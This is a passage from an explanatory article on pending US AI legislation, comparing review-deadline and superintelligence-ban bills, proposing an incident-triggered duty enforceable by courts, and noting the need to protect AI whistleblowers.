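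Government inaction, such as leaving an agency understaffed, would favour AI companies under one pending bill but halt their advanced development under another. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the security agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and let the company release the model if the agency missed the deadline. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would halt advanced development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

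A duty triggered automatically by an AI incident would need approval from the Senate and president like any other bill, but it might be easier to support. Legislators who think the warnings are exaggerated should expect the incident never to happen and the duty never to apply. Companies would probably worry that a trivial mistake could stop their work, so the definition of an incident would need a clear minimum of harm or unauthorised access.

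The mine safety agency went more than 30 years without applying its full sanction for repeated violations, which shows the risk of leaving enforcement to an agency's discretion. An AI law would work better if it relied on facts that outsiders could establish and let a court enforce the duty when the agency didn't. The law would also give companies a new reason to hide incidents, so employees who reported them would need protection. Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in a House committee since May 2025, Broadband Breakfast reports, and the committee hasn't held a markup.
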